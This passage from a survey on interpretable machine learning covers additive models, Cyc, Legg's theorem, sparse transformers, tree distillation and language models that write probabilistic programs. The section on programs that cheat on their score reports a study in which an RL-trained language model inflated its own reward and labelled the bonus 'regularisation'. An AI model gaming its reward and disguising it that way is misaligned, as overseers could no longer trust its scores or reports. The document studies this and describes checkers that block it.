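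These results are compatible with the pneumonia case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula, where they could see from the large weight on bathrooms how the model would fail. An auditor has time to do this, but someone pricing a dozen apartments may not. The experiments covered only one kind of model, one task and people without special training, so doctors or judges might behave differently.

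In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with an additive model. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a city would rent out in a given hour, and showed about half of them the model's six plots. Among participants who had to choose between the model and their own judgement, 63.9% of those who had seen the plots chose the model, compared with 60.2% of the others. People who had seen the plots were off by 109 bicycles on average and the others by 116. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers calculate that they would need about 1,300 people to detect such a small effect reliably. Participants saw the plots only once, before the task began, so some may hardly have looked at them. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share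 who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) used a stricter test of understanding for a model that recognises birds. Participants saw an explanation and had to name the species the model would choose, even if the model was wrong. This separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of birds. On a four-point scale, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 for right answers and 2.32 for wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken.

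Studies with people are slow, and some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can do the task without using the explanation. An explanation that gives people no useful information could therefore appear to work well.

### From 56 terms to 4,456

Caruana and colleagues also built a much larger additive model to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained it on data from 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs for each, and it had 4,456 terms. It was practically as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835. But reading its plots at one a minute would take about 74 hours, compared with less than an hour for the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't carefully examine every one of that many terms.

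Sorting the model's terms separately for each patient shows which ones most raise or lower that patient's predicted risk of returning to the hospital. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the four largest contributions were counts of earlier hospital stays over different periods. Usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, so individual predictions remain readable even though the whole model does not.

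Reading individual predictions is a weaker check than reading the whole model. A term that wrongly lowers the risk, as asthma did, would be at the bottom of a list that starts with the terms that raise it most. Staff are also less likely to examine predictions for patients the model rates as safe. Billa and colleagues kept their decision trees readable by limiting their depth, which doesn't make large models readable.

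The readmission model is still easier to understand in one way, because every input has a name. A larger model trained on raw text or images would have many internal parts that nobody had named.

### The argument about labels

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that these names are what makes structured models look understandable. Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, uses the sprinkler network as the example. The argument has four steps:

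1. The mathematics ignores the labels. If someone renames the five variables A to E, every calculation gives the same answer. The same diagram could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees would be a typical success.
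3. A fair comparison should therefore remove the labels from the structured model and ask whether anyone can work out what its variables represent.
4. Nobody can do this better for an unlabelled causal network than for a neural network. Structured models are therefore no more interpretable.

Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks' lack of labels, which makes it obvious that we don't know what their parts represent. When a node is labeled "sprinkler", people may think they know what it represents without ever having checked.

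This argument is strongest for hidden variables. Suppose someone fits a hidden Markov model to the ice-cream diary without weather records. The model might have one state for days with many ice creams and another for days with few. If the diary's owner ate most of the ice creams on holiday, the states may correspond to holidays rather than heat, even if the programmer has called them "hot" and "cold".

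An observed variable's meaning depends on how it was measured, and fitting the model can't change that, but its label can still mislead. In the pneumonia data, a recorded heart rate of zero meant a normal heart rate, and "asthma" meant asthma followed by intensive care. Discovering this required knowledge of hospitals that the model does not contain.

### Replies to Wentworth

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Wentworth's main point but thinks the title is overstated, because the number of parameters also matters. A structured model with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either.

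Another reply to Wentworth suggests that a structured model can be much smaller only when people understand the process well enough to restrict the model heavily, as in physics, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn. Weather simulators are an example of the first case, and additive models of credit risk of the second.

Other critics reject the idea of removing the labels. When a person designs a part, they can decide what it represents and check that it does. For example, the sprinkler variable might come from a sensor on the valve. Someone reading a handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels can predict, without testing it, that it will fail on bare trees in winter. Wentworth answered that variables in large handwritten programs also stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.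 But Wentworth accepted that the problem is much worse in a learned system of the same size.

Knowing how a model reasons is also a form of understanding, even if its variables have no names. If researchers found that a neural network was performing Bayesian inference on a huge network of unknown variables, that would be a major advance in interpretability. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way. If the variables in the sprinkler network were renamed A to E, we could still see that A affects D only through B and C, and we would know which arrow to delete if someone set B by hand. Wentworth found this argument at least partly convincing.

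Hidden Markov models can steer language models because they allow exact calculations. These calculations work even though nobody knows what the hidden Markov models' states represent.

A probabilistic programming researcher pointed out that large readable models already exist. The Unity game engine simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light, and GLEAMviz simulates how diseases spread between populations. They may be too complex for any one person to understand completely, but people designed and built them part by part.

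### Models of the whole world

Byrnes doubts that this approach could work for a model with general knowledge, which would have to include the fact that tires are usually black, the custom of not wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of which mathematical inequality to try on which problem. Lake and colleagues' drawing program is readable, but Byrnes imagines a general model as perhaps a billion times more complicated, with learned parts that mostly have no English names. Byrnes thinks a neural network would be even harder to read, but expects neither to be readable by default.

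The large simulators partly support this view. They are readable because people wrote general laws once and the program applies them everywhere. A weather simulator, for example, uses the same equations in millions of grid boxes. RenderMan contains rules for how light behaves, but artists have to supply every object in a scene. Nobody knows a short set of laws that implies the colour of tires or the rules of etiquette, so a model has to store such facts separately or learn them from examples.

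1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, goes further and argues that the matrices inside neural networks may be the most readable option available. The pseudonymous author's case rests on three claims:

- General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Evolution has produced it in no other way, and neural networks quickly overtook vision and translation systems that engineers had spent decades building by hand.
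- Matrices are the easiest such systems to study. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and in an analogue device it might be hard even to measure the strength of a connection. Researchers can copy a matrix exactly, and read or change any number in it.
- Large models are hard to understand mainly because of their subject. Any model that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent almost everything people write about.

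When 1a3orn wrote this, researchers had already found neurons that responded to Pokémon and to Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But 1a3orn acknowledged that researchers had not worked out what the vast majority of GPT-4's weights do.

The claim about matrices compares them with brains and analogue devices, not with structured models, so it matters only if general intelligence requires connected units. The record for language and images makes that plausible but doesn't prove that nothing else could work. The claim about subject matter may also be only partly right, because some of the difficulty may come from the network itself. Ordinary training rewards a network for accuracy, not for keeping related knowledge together, and scattered knowledge is harder to follow, just as a dictionary is much harder to use with its pages shuffled. One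 way to test this is to train networks with most of their weights held at zero and see whether they are easier to follow.

### Cyc

Cyc is the largest attempt to write down general knowledge by hand. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984. The plan was to enter enough common sense for the program to start learning on its own by reading ordinary text. The entries included the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

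Each entry in the Cyc knowledge base is easy to understand, and so is each conclusion. Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that Cyc can show every step of an argument, and that an auditor can trace the source of the knowledge behind each step.

By 1995, the Cyc project had produced roughly a million handwritten rules in about 100 person-years, as Lenat reported in *CYC*. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the total eventually reached about 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is an average of 15,000 assertions per person-year, or about 60 per working day, at nearly $7 each. The average in 1995 was about 40 per working day, so three decades of better tools had not sped up the work dramatically. At the later rate, a billion assertions would take about 67,000 person-years.

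Cyc did find some practical uses. Its clients have included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. An investigator can read this argument and see its weak point, which is that people who sit next to each other at work may not know each other.

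The breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Liu concludes that there is no evidence that Cyc achieved general intelligence, and also blames the secrecy of Cycorp, Cyc's developer, which made it hard for outsiders to test the system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this secrecy may be one reason Cyc had little influence on AI research. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc's approach with language models, which by then had learned a great deal of common sense from text without anyone entering it by hand.

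Cyc failed mainly in what it could do, but its readability was also limited. A person who spent five seconds on each of its 30 million assertions would need more than 20 years of full-time work to read them all. Checking every pair for conflicts would take far longer, because there are about 450 trillion pairs. As with Caruana and colleagues' readmission model, people can examine one answer at a time but can't survey everything the system might conclude.

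Cyc is weak evidence about structured models that learn their parts from data, since people wrote most of its rules. But it does show how much work it takes to avoid Byrnes's problem by having people write and name every part.

### What Legg's theorem proves

Some people in this debate cite a theorem by Shane Legg as proof that capable AI systems must be hard to understand. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited data, memory and time.

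The theorem states that if a predictor can learn every sequence with complexity up to n, then the predictor's own complexity is greater than n − c, where c is a fixed constant. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor. Build a sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and always writing the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every bit wrong.
2. A program can generate this sequence by containing a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than the predictor.
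3. If the predictor learns every sequence with complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. The predictor's complexity is therefore above n − c.

For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. It will guess every bit wrong in the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, even though this is a very simple pattern.

The theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. A very simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. A weather or language model only has to handle the patterns that occur in weather or language.

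Legg also proves that one short, fixed program can learn to predict every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, though it may get some early bits wrong. After seeing n bits, it runs each program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the data. This takes around 10⁶⁰ steps after 100 bits, so the method is useless in practice, but it is easy to understand. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor.

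A version of the theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time. But a predictor can then count as complex because it is slow, even if its program is short.

The theorem also concerns the predictor's program before it has seen any data. A short training program can produce billions of weights from a large collection of text, and the theorem sets no minimum number of weights. A long program also doesn't have to be hard to read. Legg describes a predictor close to the theorem's lower limit that consists of a short search procedure and one number about n bits long.

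Another theorem in the same paper concerns proofs that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity. Any consistent formal system that can express such a claim has a threshold, probably around 1,000 bits, above which nobody can use the system to prove it. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs of other facts about a long program, such as that it never deletes a file.

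A simple counting argument supports Byrnes better than Legg's theorem does. Suppose a model has to answer a million yes/no questions from memory, and the answers follow no pattern. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers needs a different model, so the model generally has to store about a million bits. This is equally true of Cyc, a Bayesian network, a neural network and a printed encyclopedia. People can still look things up in an encyclopedia even though nobody can hold all of it in mind.

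## Using neural networks to produce structured models

Researchers can sometimes use a neural network to produce a readable model, rather than having to choose between the two. They can train a network with so few connections that people can trace them, copy a trained network's behaviour into a tree or a program, or have a language model write a structured model and then fit it to data.

### Training a network with few connections

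If networks are hard to understand partly because ordinary training scatters related knowledge, a network with most of its weights at zero should be easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with small transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a concept can spread over many neurons. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

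After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually to the target. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still computes an update for every weight.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that performs each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they used a procedure to search for the smallest set of parts that can do the task while every other part is frozen at its average value and so carries no information about the particular input. The remaining parts have to reach a log loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These parts and their connections are the task's circuit.

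The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. When Gao and colleagues froze the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task dropped sharply, so the network needs the circuit for that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

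Another circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Someone who reads this circuit can predict that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake, and that dense models of similar ability do too. They could also cause errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

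It took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each of three circuits, which the team had chosen because they looked simple.

### The frontier between capability and readability

Gao and colleagues compared their models by log loss on Python code and average circuit size. Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the network wider without adding nonzero weights improved both measures. Widening a network from 10 million weights to 100 million while keeping one million nonzero allows more arrangements of the nonzero weights and leaves each neuron with fewer connections on average.

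This suggests that a bigger network could be both capable and readable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce this somewhat, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones.

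The researchers also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two models' internal values to correspond, with learned translations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

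A small circuit can still misrepresent how the network works. Freezing the other parts at their averages shows that the circuit can do the task alone, but the complete network might do it another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this test is imperfect. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated their main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations".

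### Reading single weights

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined weights one at a time, without choosing a task first. For each weight, their procedure is:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a large body of text where the network's predictions change most.
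2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to describe where the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".
3. Test each function by restoring the weight only at the places it picks out. This should undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo at most 25%. The function may pick out at most half of all places.
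4. Test the best function again on ten pieces of new text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, so descriptions of this kind are easy to overfit. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. But 85% of the weights in the best model have no reliable description. Even a good description covers where a weight matters but not what it contributes there.

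### Copying a trained player into a decision tree

Distillation into a structured model starts with a network that already works well, and that network doesn't have to be readable. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used distillation to turn game-playing networks into decision trees. Such a network learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, such as which way to move the paddle in the video game Pong.

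The obvious method is to record the network's games and fit a decision tree to its choices. But these records contain only situations the network reaches. The tree eventually makes a mistake that the network wouldn't, such as leaving the paddle at the wrong end of the screen, and then it has no examples of how to recover.

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, collects examples from the tree's own games:

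1. Let the network play, and record each situation with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring situations where a bad action would cost the most, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree play. For every situation it reaches, record the action that the network would have chosen.
4. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 2. After many rounds, keep the tree that does best in testing.

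Step 2 uses the network's estimates of future reward to weight each situation. The weight is the estimated reward if the network chooses the action, minus the estimated reward after the worst possible action. A wrong move might lose 0.01 points on average when the ball is moving away, because there is time to correct it, but a full point when the ball is about to arrive. The second situation would then be 100 times as likely to enter the training set.

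VIPER makes the tree much smaller, since the tree needs few questions for choices that hardly matter. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAGGER, an older method that also learns from the tree's own games but treats all situations alike. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Score in Pong | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
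| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The 769-node tree matched the network's perfect score, so the conversion caused no measurable loss on this test. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot was harder. The tree for that task had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

The Pong network took images as input, but its tree used seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. A tree that split on single pixels would be much harder to read, so someone had to supply meaningful variables first.

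It is also easier to prove things about trees than about networks. In a simplified Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. But a program that checks all starting positions at once found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, then used the program again to prove that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this fault, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it had others.

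### Why a faithful tree can be too large to read

Fidelity is the share of situations in which the copy gives the same answer as the network. A copy with higher fidelity doesn't always perform better. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a logistic regression that matched its network on 82.9% of choices in the game Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. In another game, RoadRunner, a decision tree matched its network on only 54.7% of choices but played slightly better than the network. A few wrong choices at critical moments can ruin a game, while many other differences don't affect the score.

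High fidelity can require a large tree even when the network's rule is simple. Suppose a network moves a paddle left whenever the ball is to its left. This rule compares two positions, but each question in an ordinary tree involves only one, such as whether the ball's position is below 12. On a graph of the ball's position against the paddle's, the network's boundary is a diagonal line, which the tree has to approximate with a staircase. If all combinations of positions are equally common, a tree whose staircase has n steps gives a different output from the network in 1/(4n) of cases. Fidelity of 99% therefore requires 25 steps and 50 leaves, while 99.9% requires 250 steps and 500 leaves. If the tree is also given the difference between the positions as an input, it needs only one question.

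Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, found both effects with simulated drones cooperating to reach targets on a grid. Trees with up to 15 questions in a row reached a fidelity of 78.2% when their inputs were the 14 numbers each drone observes, and 97.9% when they were 50 hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. But with the larger set of inputs, each drone's tree had about 1,800 questions. Allowing 20 questions in a row increased this to about 4,200 and raised fidelity by only 0.4 points. Limiting the trees to 10 in a row lowered fidelity to 91.2%.

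A person can follow a single decision through such a tree but can't hold the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly calls VIPER's deep trees explainable, but not interpretable in Lipton's sense of a model that people can run by hand. Farooq and Iqbal use the full trees for automatic checking and suggest that auditors read only the 8 to 15 questions on the paths that lead to likely collisions.

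Even at 97.9% fidelity, a drone's tree would differ from its network about four times in a game of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal's mathematical guarantee adds up these differences as if each could cause a collision, which makes it useless at this fidelity. They therefore compared the two in simulation. In the model built from the trees, the chance of a collision was 0.3%, while the networks collided in 0.2% of games. The chance of reaching all the targets in time was 43.8% in the model, while the networks did so in 48.2% of games. The trees were therefore more reliable for estimating safety than success.

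One way to get a smaller tree is to simplify it after extraction. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) try one simplification at a time, rerun the simplified tree on the task, and keep the change only if a statistical test shows that performance is not meaningfully worse. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly with gradient descent, so nothing is lost in converting a network to a tree. SYMPOL's trees for control tasks averaged about 50 nodes.

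### Recovering a program from a transformer

A tree copies a network's choices but not the calculations behind them. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a transformer's calculations into code. They use RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations match those of a transformer, such as selecting earlier positions in a text and combining information from them.

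The first stage rewrites the whole transformer as a program. The translation is exact if linear steps can replace the ones that rescale the network's internal values. However, the program has to represent every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became 56 lines of code, and a four-layer network became 16,201,616.

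The second stage shortens the program by removing lines that have little effect on the output. Where possible, it also replaces tables of learned numbers with named operations, such as "the same token" or "the previous position". Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line versions, which calculate each character's share of the string and choose the largest. A network that sorts numbers turned out to work by repeatedly finding the smallest number larger than the current one.

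Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on short strings and tested them on strings up to three times as long. They counted an extraction as successful if the extracted program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks where a network could handle the longer strings, and failed on all six tasks where no network could.

Huang and colleagues argue that the six failures are informative, because a network that handles only the input lengths in its training data probably hasn't learned a short general rule. This is plausible, but the method also failed on five tasks where the network did generalise. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think it might contain small programs for particular tasks.

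Extracting a structured model from a network is easier if the network is designed for it. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer in which each internal variable is a single number. By the end of training, each attention head copies one earlier number, and each small subnetwork typically combines two. An analysis program checks whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value. Symbolic regression then finds a formula for each subnetwork, and the program assembles the pieces into Python code. In one example, it recovered the rule for whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. The method applies only to networks built this way, whereas Huang and colleagues worked with ordinary transformers.

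### Language models that write structured models

A language model can also propose the variables and connections of a structured model, while ordinary statistical software sets the numbers. The sprinkler example shows how the two can work together:

1. Proposal. The language model receives a description of the data and writes a probabilistic program, such as the sprinkler network with 11 numbers.
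2. Fitting. Statistical software sets the 11 numbers from the records.
3. Criticism. Another program simulates days from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. In the simulation, dry pavement is slippery about 24% of the time in both seasons. In the records, it is slippery 5% of the time in summer and 40% in winter.
4. Revision. The language model receives this comparison and adds an arrow from season to slipperiness. The software fits the new model, which has 13 numbers.

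The loop keeps whichever version predicts held-out days best. It automates the search for missing arrows, which otherwise depends on a person noticing the problem. The final model is as readable as one written by hand, even though nobody can read the language model that wrote it. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar recent system by Kanda and colleagues, which uses standard statistical diagnostics to guide new proposals.

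*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that needs no records of real outcomes. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, a language model describes 20 situations that would lead to an outcome and condenses them into yes/no factors, such as stable employment. It then reviews this list, drops or rewrites factors that don't separate the outcomes, and adds any that are missing.

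Next, the language model rates up to 256 combinations of factors on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The software fits a logistic regression with a weight for each factor and each pair of factors, and at the same time estimates the probability each phrase stands for. With eight factors, the regression has 37 parameters. For a new applicant, the language model only identifies which factors apply, and the regression calculates the probability from them.

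Across five datasets, this system scored 78.6% with the open model Qwen-3-32B, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.2 and 68.1% for DeepSeek R1, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these tests. Users can also edit the readable model exactly, whereas telling a language model to ignore credit history doesn't guarantee that it will. In one loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero in the readable model raised the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%.

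However, the regression summarises the language model's judgements rather than what happened to real borrowers. If the language model wrongly treats a factor as a cause of default, the regression contains the same mistake, although a reader can now see it. The language model can also misread an application. In a human check of 150 cases, it was right 91.5% of the time about whether an application contained enough information to determine a given factor.

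### Programs that cheat on their score

When the loop scores programs on data, the score has to measure how well they predict. Karwowski and colleagues studied a case where the score failed to do this. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write probabilistic programs in the Python library PyMC. Each program had to explain three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the observed flips.

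Each program computes its own score, and PyMC lets a programmer add any number to it. Human modellers use this feature to express expert knowledge, but a program can also use it to inflate its score. The table compares a program that treats every bias as equally likely with the same program with 10 added to its score.

| Result of three flips | Honest program | With a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 results with all flips alike | 1/4 | 5,507 |
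| Each of the 6 mixed results | 1/12 | 1,836 |
| Total over all 8 results | 1 | 22,026 |

The bonus multiplies every probability by e¹⁰, so the program's score for three heads rises from −1.39 to 8.61. The program doesn't describe the coin any better, because the relative probabilities of the results stay the same. Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking, which they define as writing a program whose probabilities for all possible data don't add up to 1.

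The language model found such tricks within the first five training steps in both runs. In some programs it labelled the bonus "regularisation" or "smoothness", which makes it look like normal statistical practice. Other programs used the observed flips to set the coin's bias before predicting those same flips, or counted the data twice.

A program without an exploit can't score above zero here, because no probability is greater than 1. The highest-scoring programs reached between 7 and 20, the maximum the researchers allowed. These programs were still rare when training stopped after fewer than 30 steps. Only 106 of about 34,600 working programs scored above zero, though this measure could miss smaller bonuses. About 4% of the programs added a term directly to the score. Before training, fewer than 1% of the programs from seven language models contained any suspected exploit. The experiment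 shows that training finds the exploits quickly, but not how common they would become in a longer run.

### Restricting the language

Karwowski and colleagues' remedy is to remove the tools for cheating from the programming language. Their safe language has three rules:

- A program must use each data point exactly once, by observing it. Afterwards it may use the value freely, for example to predict the next data point.
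- A program may not add terms to its own score.
- A program may not add two probability distributions together without rescaling the result, since the total would then be 2.

They prove that every program that follows these rules assigns probabilities that add up to 1. With two coin flips, for example, the program's probabilities for the first flip add up to 1, and so do its probabilities for the second, whatever the first flip was. The probabilities of the four possible outcomes therefore also add up to 1, and the same argument extends to any number of flips.

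This makes the score meaningful again, because the logarithm of a probability is a proper scoring rule only if the probabilities are valid. Under the three rules, a program can raise its average score on new data only by describing the source of the data better. The three rules resemble those that make inference exact in probabilistic circuits, which also restrict how a model may combine its variables.

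Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers based on these rules. SafePyMC inspects PyMC models before they run. It rejected all 20 exploits in a set chosen from the highest-scoring programs, and accepted the one honest program they tried. It can't catch everything, because a Python program can alter itself while running. SafeStan checks programs in Stan, a statistical modeling language that is more restricted than Python and so allows stronger guarantees.

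The researchers also used SafeStan during 12 steps of training, after automatically translating the PyMC programs into Stan. The system penalised eight of the 4,800 programs. SafeStan caught three, which added to their own score or used the data to select which part of the program ran. A cruder filter penalised the other five only because their comments mentioned PyMC's command for adding to the score. This run used a light version of SafeStan without the full compiler check. It shows that the checker can work inside training, but with so few exploits to catch, it gives little evidence of how many the checker would miss.

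The restriction also excludes some legitimate models. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from the web and had a language model try to rewrite them for SafeStan. About 62% needed no changes or only mechanical ones. Many of the others used starting assumptions whose probabilities don't add to 1, such as treating every real number as equally likely. Replacing these with very wide but proper distributions, and adding a built-in way to mix distributions, would raise the share to an estimated 79.5%.

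## Limiting capabilities by restricting the form of the model

Karwowski and colleagues' safe language prevents likelihood hacking by making it impossible to write a program that does it. Some researchers hope to keep AI systems from having dangerous abilities in the same way. A model's form, meaning its formula or architecture, determines which functions it can express, one for each setting of its parameters, and training only chooses among them. If none of these functions performs a task, no training data or objective can produce a model that does.

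A fitted additive risk score that turns 30 numbers about a patient into a probability of death can't write code, because its only output is one number. It also can't plan, because it has no memory and computes every answer with the same short list of additions. Even with terms for pairs of inputs, an additive model can't learn some simple patterns, however much data it is trained on. One example is a rule whose answer is "yes" when an odd number of three yes/no inputs are "yes". A correct model would score each of the four odd combinations above each of the four even ones, so the odd combinations would have a higher total score. But every term that uses only one or two of the inputs contributes equally to both totals, so the totals are always the same.

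A language model that refuses to write malware offers weaker protection than a risk score, because a model of its form can write malware and only its current weights prevent it. A risk score's form guarantees that it lacks certain abilities, but not that using it is harmless. The pneumonia model could not plan or write code, but a hospital that trusted it could still have sent asthma patients home.

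### Where the guarantee weakens

Requiring a model to belong to a particular family often does little to limit what it can do. In a Bayesian network, a node with two parents can be "no" when both parents are "yes", and "yes" otherwise. This is a NAND gate, and engineers can build any digital circuit from enough of them. The language model in the earlier cost comparison does about 20 billion operations per token, and one multiplication takes a few thousand gates, so a Bayesian network with tens of trillions of nodes could do the same calculation. The network would write code as well as the original, even though anyone could read the four-row table at each node.

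Nobody would build such a network, but it shows that a guarantee has to come from specific limits, such as a limit on the number of nodes. Researchers have proved some limits of this kind, including one on how many different tokens a hidden Markov model can predict with near certainty, but that limit doesn't separate dangerous text from harmless text. A probabilistic program in a general-purpose language has no comparable limit, because the language can express any computation.

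A simple model can also be part of a more capable system. Suppose a short program has a model estimate the chance of success for each of 1,000 plans, then carries out the one with the highest estimate. This system chooses plans, although the model only makes predictions. Similarly, adding search makes a chess network much stronger without changing its weights.

The extreme case is a universal Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. One known design has only 22 rules, which anyone can read, yet it can run any program written on the tape. So a guarantee about a small model is of little use unless it also covers the memory the model can use, the actions its outputs trigger and the programs that call it.

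### Restricted construction or later inspection

Many people in computer security believe that the way to make a complex system safe is to restrict how it is built, not to inspect the finished product. For example, programmers who write their own code can be sure that they put no backdoor in it, but it is much harder to be sure that a compiled program of unknown origin has none.

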